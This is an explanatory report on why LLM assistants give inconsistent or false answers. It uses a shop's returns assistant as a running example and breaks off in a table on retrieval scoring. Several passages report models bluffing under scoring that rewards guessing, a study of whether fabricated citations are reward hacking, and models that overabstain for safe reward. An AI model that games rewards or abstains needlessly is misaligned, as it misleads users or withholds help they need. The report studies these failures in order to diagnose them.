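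Outputs can differ even at temperature zero. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran the same request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different outputs, a count repeated in Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026). This happens because computers store a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,000 + 8 is rounded up to 1,010.

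Other users' requests can change a model's reply to the same prompt. To save time, the server processes requests from several users together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip's routines split long sums into blocks, and so the order in which they add the numbers. This changes the results very slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one comes first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply can diverge.

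In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab says outputs vary mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size. The company argued that the mechanism many engineers had blamed, in which parallel parts of the chip finish in an unpredictable order, is rarely the problem. When it replaced the routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the variation stopped when the company removed the suspected cause. Morph puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, which helps to explain why providers don't offer it by default.

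A company that runs its own model can test for this by sending the recorded input repeatedly to an otherwise idle server, then repeating the test while the server handles other requests. If the outputs match when the server is idle but differ when it is busy, batching is the likely cause. A company that rents its model, like the shop, can't control the batch, so it can only measure how much variation remains at temperature zero.

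### Wording, position and length

Customers rarely ask the same question in the same words. To test whether wording matters, an investigator writes several versions of a question with the same meaning and runs each one many times, because ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of wording. If "Can I send these back?" fails in 2 of 20 runs and "Am I still able to return these?" fails in 14 of 20, the wording almost certainly matters. If they fail in 6 and 8 runs, the difference may be due to chance.

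Rabanser and colleagues generated five paraphrases of each task for 15 models and found that sensitivity to wording differed widely between models. Most of the models coped well when the researchers made outside tools time out or return errors, so trouble with mere rewording is surprising. Their score is a model's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the originals. This can understate the problem, since a model would still get a perfect score if rewording broke ten tasks and fixed ten others. Comparing the results task by task is better for diagnosis.

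*Humanity's First Exam* found that, among the 12 best models, most prompt families with any failure had only one version that ever failed. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined. Versions sometimes differ in their pictures or details as well as their wording, so one may be harder than the others. Still, an engineer who had tested only one of the other three could have missed the problem.

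An answer can also depend on where the relevant passage is in the model's input and how much other text surrounds it, and these need separate tests. To test position, the shop could put the current returns policy first, then in the middle, then last among ten retrieved passages, keeping everything else the same. To test length, it would keep the policy in one place and add irrelevant passages. If the trace shows that the policy was missing from the input, the shop needs neither test.

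Sensitivity to length varies greatly between models. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of assistants that must use evidence from earlier in a conversation, found that after roughly 80,000 tokens of conversation, GPT-5 still correctly answered 94% of the questions it had originally got right. The study reported much larger losses for models with openly available weights. Some of GPT-5's 6% loss could be ordinary variation between runs, so a test of length should also include reruns at the original length.

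### Conversations spread over several turns

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. A customer might ask about returning something, then say it is a pair of headphones, and only in her third message say when she bought them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects a model's answers. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries and school mathematics, and split each into pieces. One problem is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before the boy is ready, then gives the other facts one message at a time.

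Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when instructions were split over several turns of conversation than when the models received them whole. To check whether splitting the instructions had damaged them, the researchers also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. Performance stayed at 95% of its level with the complete instructions, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns.

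Laban and colleagues ran each case ten times to separate a model's good runs from its bad ones. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could usually still do the task in a good run, but their bad runs became much worse.

Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received a complete instruction, but it helped little when the instruction was divided across a conversation. Unreliability there was still 29.7 points with both the model and the simulated user at zero. A small difference in an early reply changes the input for every later one, so the conversations diverge. The study also found that models often attempt a full answer before they have all the facts, guess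 what is missing, and then rely on that attempt when they receive the real facts. Translation, where a model can handle each new piece separately, showed no comparable loss.

Newer models have improved only slightly. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Found in Conversation* (2026) achieved a larger gain with training aimed at the problem, raising the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on divided tasks. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how developers train models.

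In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) at Jilin University tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause it to fail. They took finished conversations, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but individual results changed considerably in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Earlier replies evidently help in some conversations and hurt in others.

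Some of those reversals would have happened in a plain rerun, so the researchers compared edited versions of 40 conversations with one model against fresh reruns of the unedited ones. The edited versions still did better, which is much stronger evidence that the earlier replies were a cause. The researchers also ran 60 single-reply edits that had made a large difference three times each at temperature zero. Only 43 had the same kind of effect every time, so an investigator has to repeat the test for a cause as well as the original failure.

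Retrieval can also cause a conversation to go wrong. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, divided 750 questions in a similar way and tested ten models with seven retrieval methods. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. Some systems retrieved the wrong documents because of the conversational wording, while others retrieved the right ones but the model failed to combine them. The shop could tell these failures apart by checking in the trace whether the current returns policy ever reached the model.

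Laban and colleagues advise users who are stuck to start a new conversation and put everything in one message. This also works as a diagnostic test. If the shop's assistant fails in 8 of 20 runs of the original conversation and in none of 20 runs of the single message, the conversation is probably causing the failure.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians have a way to express how much of a system's error repeats. Bias is the part of the error that remains in the system's average answer, and variance is the part that comes from its answers differing between runs. For squared error,

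error = bias² + variance.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average score is *p*, again the share of runs that are right. Bias² is then (1 − *p*)² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to the error rate, 1 − *p*. Assistant A has *p* = 0.9 on every task, so its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, or 90% of its error. Assistant B's average error is also 0.1, but all of it is bias.

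The split indicates which repairs can work. Suppose the shop runs its assistant five times on each question and sends the majority answer. If each run is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time, but if each run is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting reduces variance but makes the system more likely to give whatever answer the model favours. It also doesn't help with a step that the system can't undo, such as paying a refund.

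In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured the share of error due to variance in several models, mostly with at least 30 answers per question. The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was due to variance. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance still accounted for a larger share of their error. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, since a run may become long because it has already gone wrong.

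The effect of model size was mixed. In one family of models, larger versions made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Inconsistency is measured as the share of error due to variance, so a larger model can have less total error and still be less consistent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change, as theory predicts.

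They infer that failures of very capable systems will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited, because the commercial models they tested date from 2025 and the tasks had clear right answers. They expect bias to dominate, however, where developers have trained a model towards a badly specified goal.

### Agents, and when variation is harmless

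An agent can vary in its actions and costs as well as its results. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on customer-service tasks and on research tasks that required web browsing and file handling. They set the temperature to zero where they could. Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose much faster. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order.

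The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded 24 that earlier work had found to contain errors. They also used only one software framework for each set of tasks, and another might give different results. The finding is therefore better evidence that accuracy and consistency don't always go together than it is of any particular agent's reliability.

Rabanser and colleagues do not treat all variation as a defect. A brainstorming tool would be useless if it gave the same ideas every time, and an agent that can reach a result by several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Variation can also improve results when a program can check them. A coding agent that succeeds in one run out of three is useful if tests reliably reject the other two. The tolerable level of unreliability also depends on whether someone reviews the output before it is acted on.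 An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if its decisions take effect immediately.

An investigator therefore has to decide what should stay the same before counting differences. The shop's assistant may phrase its reply in twenty ways, but customers in the same position should get the same decision and the same amount of money. Comparing replies word for word would count many harmless differences in wording as failures. Disagreement between answers can be a sign that a model is making something up, but agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct. If retrieval always fetches the old policy page, the assistant can give every customer the same wrong return period, and rerunning it won't reveal the error unless the investigator checks the answer against the current policy.

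## False statements: their kinds and how training produces them

The shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return her headphones, but the limit is 30. An investigator can compare this reply with the shop's actual policy or with the text the model received. If retrieval supplied the old policy page, which says 60 days, the reply is false but faithful to its source. If retrieval supplied the current page, the reply is both false and unfaithful. A reply can also be true but unfaithful, as when the model receives the old page and answers "30 days" anyway. People use "hallucination" for both falsehood and unfaithfulness, so anyone reporting a hallucination should specify what the reply failed to match.

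### Contradictions and additions

A reply can contradict its source or add to it. If a returns policy doesn't mention postage and the assistant promises free return postage, it has added a claim, which may be true. Additions are harder to catch than contradictions because nothing in the source conflicts with them. The same division applies to claims about the world. A model can get a well-documented fact wrong, or make up something that no record confirms or refutes.

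*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines these distinctions in a scheme of 11 categories. The table gives an example of each from the shop.

| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from the instruction | Wrong type of task | Asked to translate the returns policy, the model summarises it |
| | Unmet requirement | Asked for one sentence, the model writes five |
| Departs from the supplied text | Contradiction | The page gives 30 days and the reply gives 60 |
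| | Baseless information | The reply promises free postage, which the page doesn't mention |
| | Omission | A summary of the policy leaves out the time limit |
| Inconsistent with itself | Contradiction | The reply refuses the return, then explains how to post the headphones |
| | Incoherent structure | The reply repeats one sentence three times |
| Contradicts known facts | Recall error | The reply names the wrong manufacturer |
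| | Inference error | The reply mixes up the release dates of two products |
| Fabricates facts | Fabricated entity | The reply recommends headphones that don't exist |
| | Fictional attribution | The reply credits a real sound engineer with praise that nobody can trace |

An investigator with the trace can check for most kinds of unfaithfulness by reading it, but checking a statement against the world requires outside knowledge. Software needs this knowledge too. Xu and colleagues trained a model to detect and label hallucinations, and it distinguished faulty outputs from sound ones 89% of the time on their own test set. It did much worse on recall and inference errors, which it often labeled as correct. The researchers attributed this mainly to gaps in the detector's background knowledge.

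Not everyone would call all 11 categories hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the word only for plausible but false statements. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also counts failures to follow instructions as hallucination, and reserves "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that often change from run to run. Users apply the word loosely too. In *My AI is Lying to Me*, a study of reviews of AI apps, 38% of 350 reported hallucinations were factual errors, and nonsensical or irrelevant output was the next most common type.

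It seems better not to count instruction errors as false statements. A customer who asks for one sentence and gets five true ones may be annoyed but won't be misled, and the main theory of why models make false statements does not explain why they miscount sentences.

### Why true training text still produces false statements

Much of the text on the internet is false, and a model trained on it will repeat some of the falsehoods. But pretraining creates pressure towards false statements even when the training text contains none, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, released a preprint in September 2025 and published the paper in *Nature* in April 2026.

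The proof shows that if a model could write only true statements, it could also be used to tell true statements from false ones. So if telling them apart is impossible, reliably writing true ones is too. This link is useful because statisticians already understand a good deal about when yes-or-no judgements go wrong.

To make this exact, divide all the plausible texts that a model could write into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now give the model an "is it valid?" test. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model accepts an item if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that

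err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and the share of the training source that those texts make up.

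The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to misjudge an item. An error that the model accepts makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. If the model rejects valid texts, calibration still requires it to give all the rejected texts together about the probability they have in the source. Each valid text among them has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones can account for little of this total, and the rest goes to errors.

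To see how the bound works, suppose a source states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and the training sample covers 800 of them. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. For each of the other 200 people, a calibrated model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects these people's true birthdays along with the false ones. Those 200 true birthdays are a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. With δ at zero, the bound is 20% minus 1,000/364,000, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 19.9%. It is below 20% because one in 365 guesses about the missing people is right.

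The model could avoid these errors by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then put all its probability on statements that make up only 80% of the source, so δ would be 20% and the bound would fall below zero. Pretraining discourages this because it rewards a model for giving high probability to whatever text comes next, and the source does mention those people. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its pretraining score.

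### Facts that appear once

Nobody can list the facts missing from a training set, but the facts that appear in it only once can be used to estimate how common the missing ones are. If one statement is removed from the set, the rest still covers the same fact unless that fact appeared exactly once. The share of statements whose fact appears once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will concern a fact missing from the set. Kalai and colleagues trace this estimator to Alan Turing.

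Einstein's birthday appears in many places, while another person's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *N*, the number of training examples. |*E*_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for birthdays, and "min" means the smallest such number across all questions. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about sr, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

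The number of once-mentioned facts matters because it indicates how many facts the training text never mentioned. This does not imply that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong, since a model may have memorised all of them.

The theorem assumes that each fact is random and unrelated to the others. This assumption suits birthdays better than nationalities, which a model can often infer from a name. The theorem is consistent with models rarely getting country capitals wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training data. Kalai and colleagues report that a follow-up test by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely supports the predicted link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

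The singleton rate explains invented references less well. Most published works appear many times online, in reading lists and other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues instead attribute these errors to a model that is badly suited to its task. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, just as a model that reads tokens is badly suited to counting letters. This is plausible, but it means the singleton rate alone can't predict which facts a model will get wrong.

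### Why post-training leaves the problem

A finished model's error rate can fall below these bounds. Post-training can teach the model to answer "I don't know" about the 200 missing people, which breaks its calibration but avoids false answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that many techniques reduce hallucination, but argue that it persists because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

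Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing never lowers a model's expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions could give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 out of 10, lower than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

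Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much the scoring rule can matter. The last two columns give scores with one or three points subtracted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
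| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If developers use such leaderboards to choose training data and methods, they will tend to choose those that make models guess.

Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, argues in a talk that post-training destroys calibration by treating "I don't know" like an error (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested four families of open models and found that the stage of post-training that favours preferred answers made all four more overconfident on multiple-choice questions, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while hardly changing their accuracy. But a single rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the difference. "Destroys"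 therefore looks too strong for these models, since their probabilities still distinguished answers likely to be correct from unlikely ones.

### Penalties, and telling the model about them

The classic remedy is to penalise errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering has an expected score of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of being right. Abstaining scores zero. Setting *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes the two equal at *p* = *t*, so answering is better only when *p* is above *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from answering. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

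*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a single penalty for errors sets a single confidence threshold for answering, and no threshold suits every question. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for a lift's load capacity could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state their own scoring rule. A question might specify that abstaining earns 75% credit and errors earn none, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3. A model can then guess when the rule favours guessing and abstain otherwise.

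They tried this on four leading models of the time, with and without a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. In the table, each arrow runs from the score without the safeguard to the score with it. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors cost 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to guess | Errors cost 1, rule stated |
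|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard raised every score when a rule was stated. Without one, it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. The gains in the "told to guess" column are less impressive than they look, because the researchers used a different safeguard there. The models could not abstain, so each picked the better of its two answers.

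All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But without the safeguard, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

Small open models do worse at following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of models with roughly 3 to 8 billion weights on trivia questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Moon then added a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Because rates this high have little room to rise, Moon also looked at four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Changing the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than changing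 the threshold did.

Moon also gave the 12 models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely changed when the threshold did. A tester who often sees a model abstain should therefore vary the threshold before concluding that the model follows it.

Training may help. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports a training method that gives fine control over the threshold while largely preserving a model's other abilities. Moon's own attempt went less well. A model trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more permissive threshold of 30%, which was not used in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose.

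Ordinary software can also compare an answer's estimated chance of being right with a threshold, and block the answer if the chance is too low. When Moon tried this with a threshold of 50%, the software let through 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models had answered only 7% of the same questions. But the estimates have to be adjusted on questions similar to those the software will be used on. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia and used them on another, less familiar set, the software did worse at a threshold of 75% than a system that never answers. The shop would need a few hundred checked answers to its own customers' questions before it could rely on such a filter.

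### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Several researchers argue that no scoring rule can solve the problem. The best-known proof, by Ziwei Xu and others in 2024, treats the truth as a function that assigns the correct output to every input. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) explains that, under this definition, no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. According to *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), this is because a language model is a computable function, and no such function can learn all the others. In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), the same researchers argue that hallucination follows from the design of current language models, and that incentives change only how it appears.

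OpenAI replies that a model can abstain. This is compatible with the proof because the two define hallucination differently. Under the proof's definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, so only an omniscient model could avoid hallucinating. The proof also concerns all possible inputs, so it doesn't establish a minimum error rate on the questions people ask. A customer who reads "I don't know" instead of a false return period has not been misled, whatever happened inside the model.

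Abstaining on the right questions is harder. A model that always declines makes no false statements but is useless, so a model needs to estimate its own chance of being right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models do this reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Moon's filter offers a rough measure for small models on open questions. At a threshold of 50%, it achieved about 39% of the improvement over always abstaining that perfect selection would have achieved. The signal is useful, but filtering on it still lets many errors through and blocks some right answers.

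### Doubts about scoring as the main cause

Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows which safeguards a developer would adopt under each scoring rule. They did not train a model under each rule and compare the results, so the experiment does not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from past scoring.

Other incentives could also teach a model to bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones. A developer could therefore rewrite every benchmark and still have this problem. The paper holds that some hallucination is inevitable and that scoring increases it, which fits the evidence better than a purely structural or purely incentive-based account.

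Invented references can be used to test whether false statements come from training incentives or from lack of knowledge. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models at different stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. When asked for sources, post-trained models fabricated much more, while the three pretrained-only models in the original sample fabricated less. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

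One would expect this if training had rewarded answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that rated output only by surface features of its citations, not by whether the cited sources existed. The post-trained models' output scored higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

But Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it didn't. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, including instructions to supply sources they don't have. Asked whether reward is the cause, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven". A stronger test would have to change the reward during training.

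### The cost of "I don't know"

A model that abstains also withholds some right answers. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini always to guess on SimpleQA, its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, almost ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one. For most purposes that is a worse result, though someone who can check every suggestion might accept it.

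Models can also abstain too often. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), a version of Mistral trained to state its confidence declined 34.5% of the questions on one test and 27.6% on another, which lowered its accuracy. The reward probably encouraged this, because answering "unknown" with a stated confidence of zero earned as much as the best-scored wrong answer, so the model could get a safe reward without attempting the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) measures needless abstention separately as the "false abstention cost", which counts refusals on questions that the model should have answered. Without such a measure, a developer can lower the hallucination rate by making a model less useful.

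### Current rates

Published hallucination rates have different numerators and denominators, so two similar figures can describe very different models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, reports three figures. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

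In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67, which means it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. When they did not give a right answer, they nearly always declined to answer or answered only in part.

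A low hallucination rate by itself is weak evidence of quality. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Progress on the benchmark's net score is easier to interpret. When the benchmark began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score has since risen to 67, which understates the improvement because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy.

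Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's reported rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). The new rate is not comparable with Gemini 4's similar rate of 4%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the system card gives "barely any details" about the test and omits even the number of questions. The fall is encouraging if OpenAI used the same test for both models, but outsiders can't tell what 4.2% means for their own use.

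Newer models don't always hallucinate less. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Rates also depend on where the model gets its information. Google's factuality benchmark scores models separately on using a supplied text, recalling facts from memory, searching the web and describing images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from an earlier generation of models, scored 30.6% from memory, 62.1% with a supplied text and 73.2% with search. The shop's assistant answers from supplied policy pages, so a test of memory would be a poor guide to its performance.

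The shop can measure its own rate and choose a penalty that reflects how serious an error is. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It subtracts four points for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 80%. It does not tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures how they behave for ordinary customers. Suppose one version of the shop's assistant gets 170 of 200 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 10. It scores 0.85 − 4 × 0.10 = 0.45. A more cautious version that gets 150 right and 5 wrong, and passes 45 to staff, scores 0.75 − 4 × 0.025 = 0.65. The cautious version is better at that penalty if the shop has staff to answer the other 45 customers.

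## Tracing a false statement to its source

Once reruns have shown that a false answer repeats, an investigator can look for its cause by controlling what the model receives. The investigator first checks the trace to see whether the right passage reached the model, then gives the model that passage directly, then asks the question many times without any documents, and finally removes information needed to answer it. This order saves the effort of studying how a model misread a passage it never received.

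### Did the right passage reach the model?

A passage can get lost at several points. Software first cuts the documents into short passages, called chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Many systems then use another model, a reranker, to reorder the fetched chunks and pass on only the best few.

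Cutting a document into chunks can keep the search from finding a passage. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search ranked it too low to fetch. The shop would have the same problem if the heading "Headphones" ended up in one chunk and the 30-day limit in the next.

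*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for the step where evidence was lost. For each wrong answer, the tool checks how much of the necessary evidence was among the chunks considered for reranking, and then how much was in the model's final input. If either share is below 70%, the tool attributes the error to that step. If the model received all the evidence and still answered wrongly, the tool attributes the error to the model. In one case study, an engineer compared overlapping chunks with non-overlapping ones. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the system without overlap found more of the evidence and then lost more of it in the ranking.

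If the right passage is missing from the input, the model can't have misread it, but it may still be partly at fault because it could have declined to answer. If the input contains some relevant text, the investigator has to decide whether it was enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

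A sufficient context can still support a wrong answer. The shop's old policy page is sufficient by this definition because it clearly states a return period of 60 days. Showing that a context is sufficient therefore rules out missing information as the cause of the error, but not false information.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the context was sufficient, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used it to sort the answers of several 2024 models. Even with sufficient context, the models gave some wrong answers, so better retrieval alone would not have fixed every error. With insufficient context, the leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time, partly because they had learned the answer in training or guessed correctly. A filter that blocked every answer with insufficient context would therefore discard many correct ones.

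Adding documents also made the models decline to answer less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is intended, since the documents contained many of the answers. But the models also often gave false answers when the documents were insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context makes a model more confident.

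A yes-or-no label for sufficiency is too crude for some questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies questions that the documents only partly cover, so the model should answer one part and decline another. For example, a customer may ask how long she has to return her headphones and who pays the postage, when the documents cover only one of these.

### Scoring the retriever and the generator separately

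An investigator with hundreds of wrong answers needs overall measures as well as individual traces. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu et al., 2024) breaks each answer into separate claims and compares them with a reference answer and with the retrieved passages. Claim recall, which measures the retriever, is the share of the reference answer's claims that the passages contain. Context utilisation, which measures the model, is the share of the claims found in the passages that also appear in the model's answer. The tool also separates wrong claims that a retrieved passage supports from those that no retrieved passage supports.

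The researchers tested two retrievers with four models on 4,162 questions. The retrievers were BM25, which searches by keyword, and E5-Mistral, which searches by meaning. The table gives results for two of the models, in percent.

| Retriever and model | Claim recall | Context utilisation | Wrong claims found in a passage | Wrong claims found in no passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
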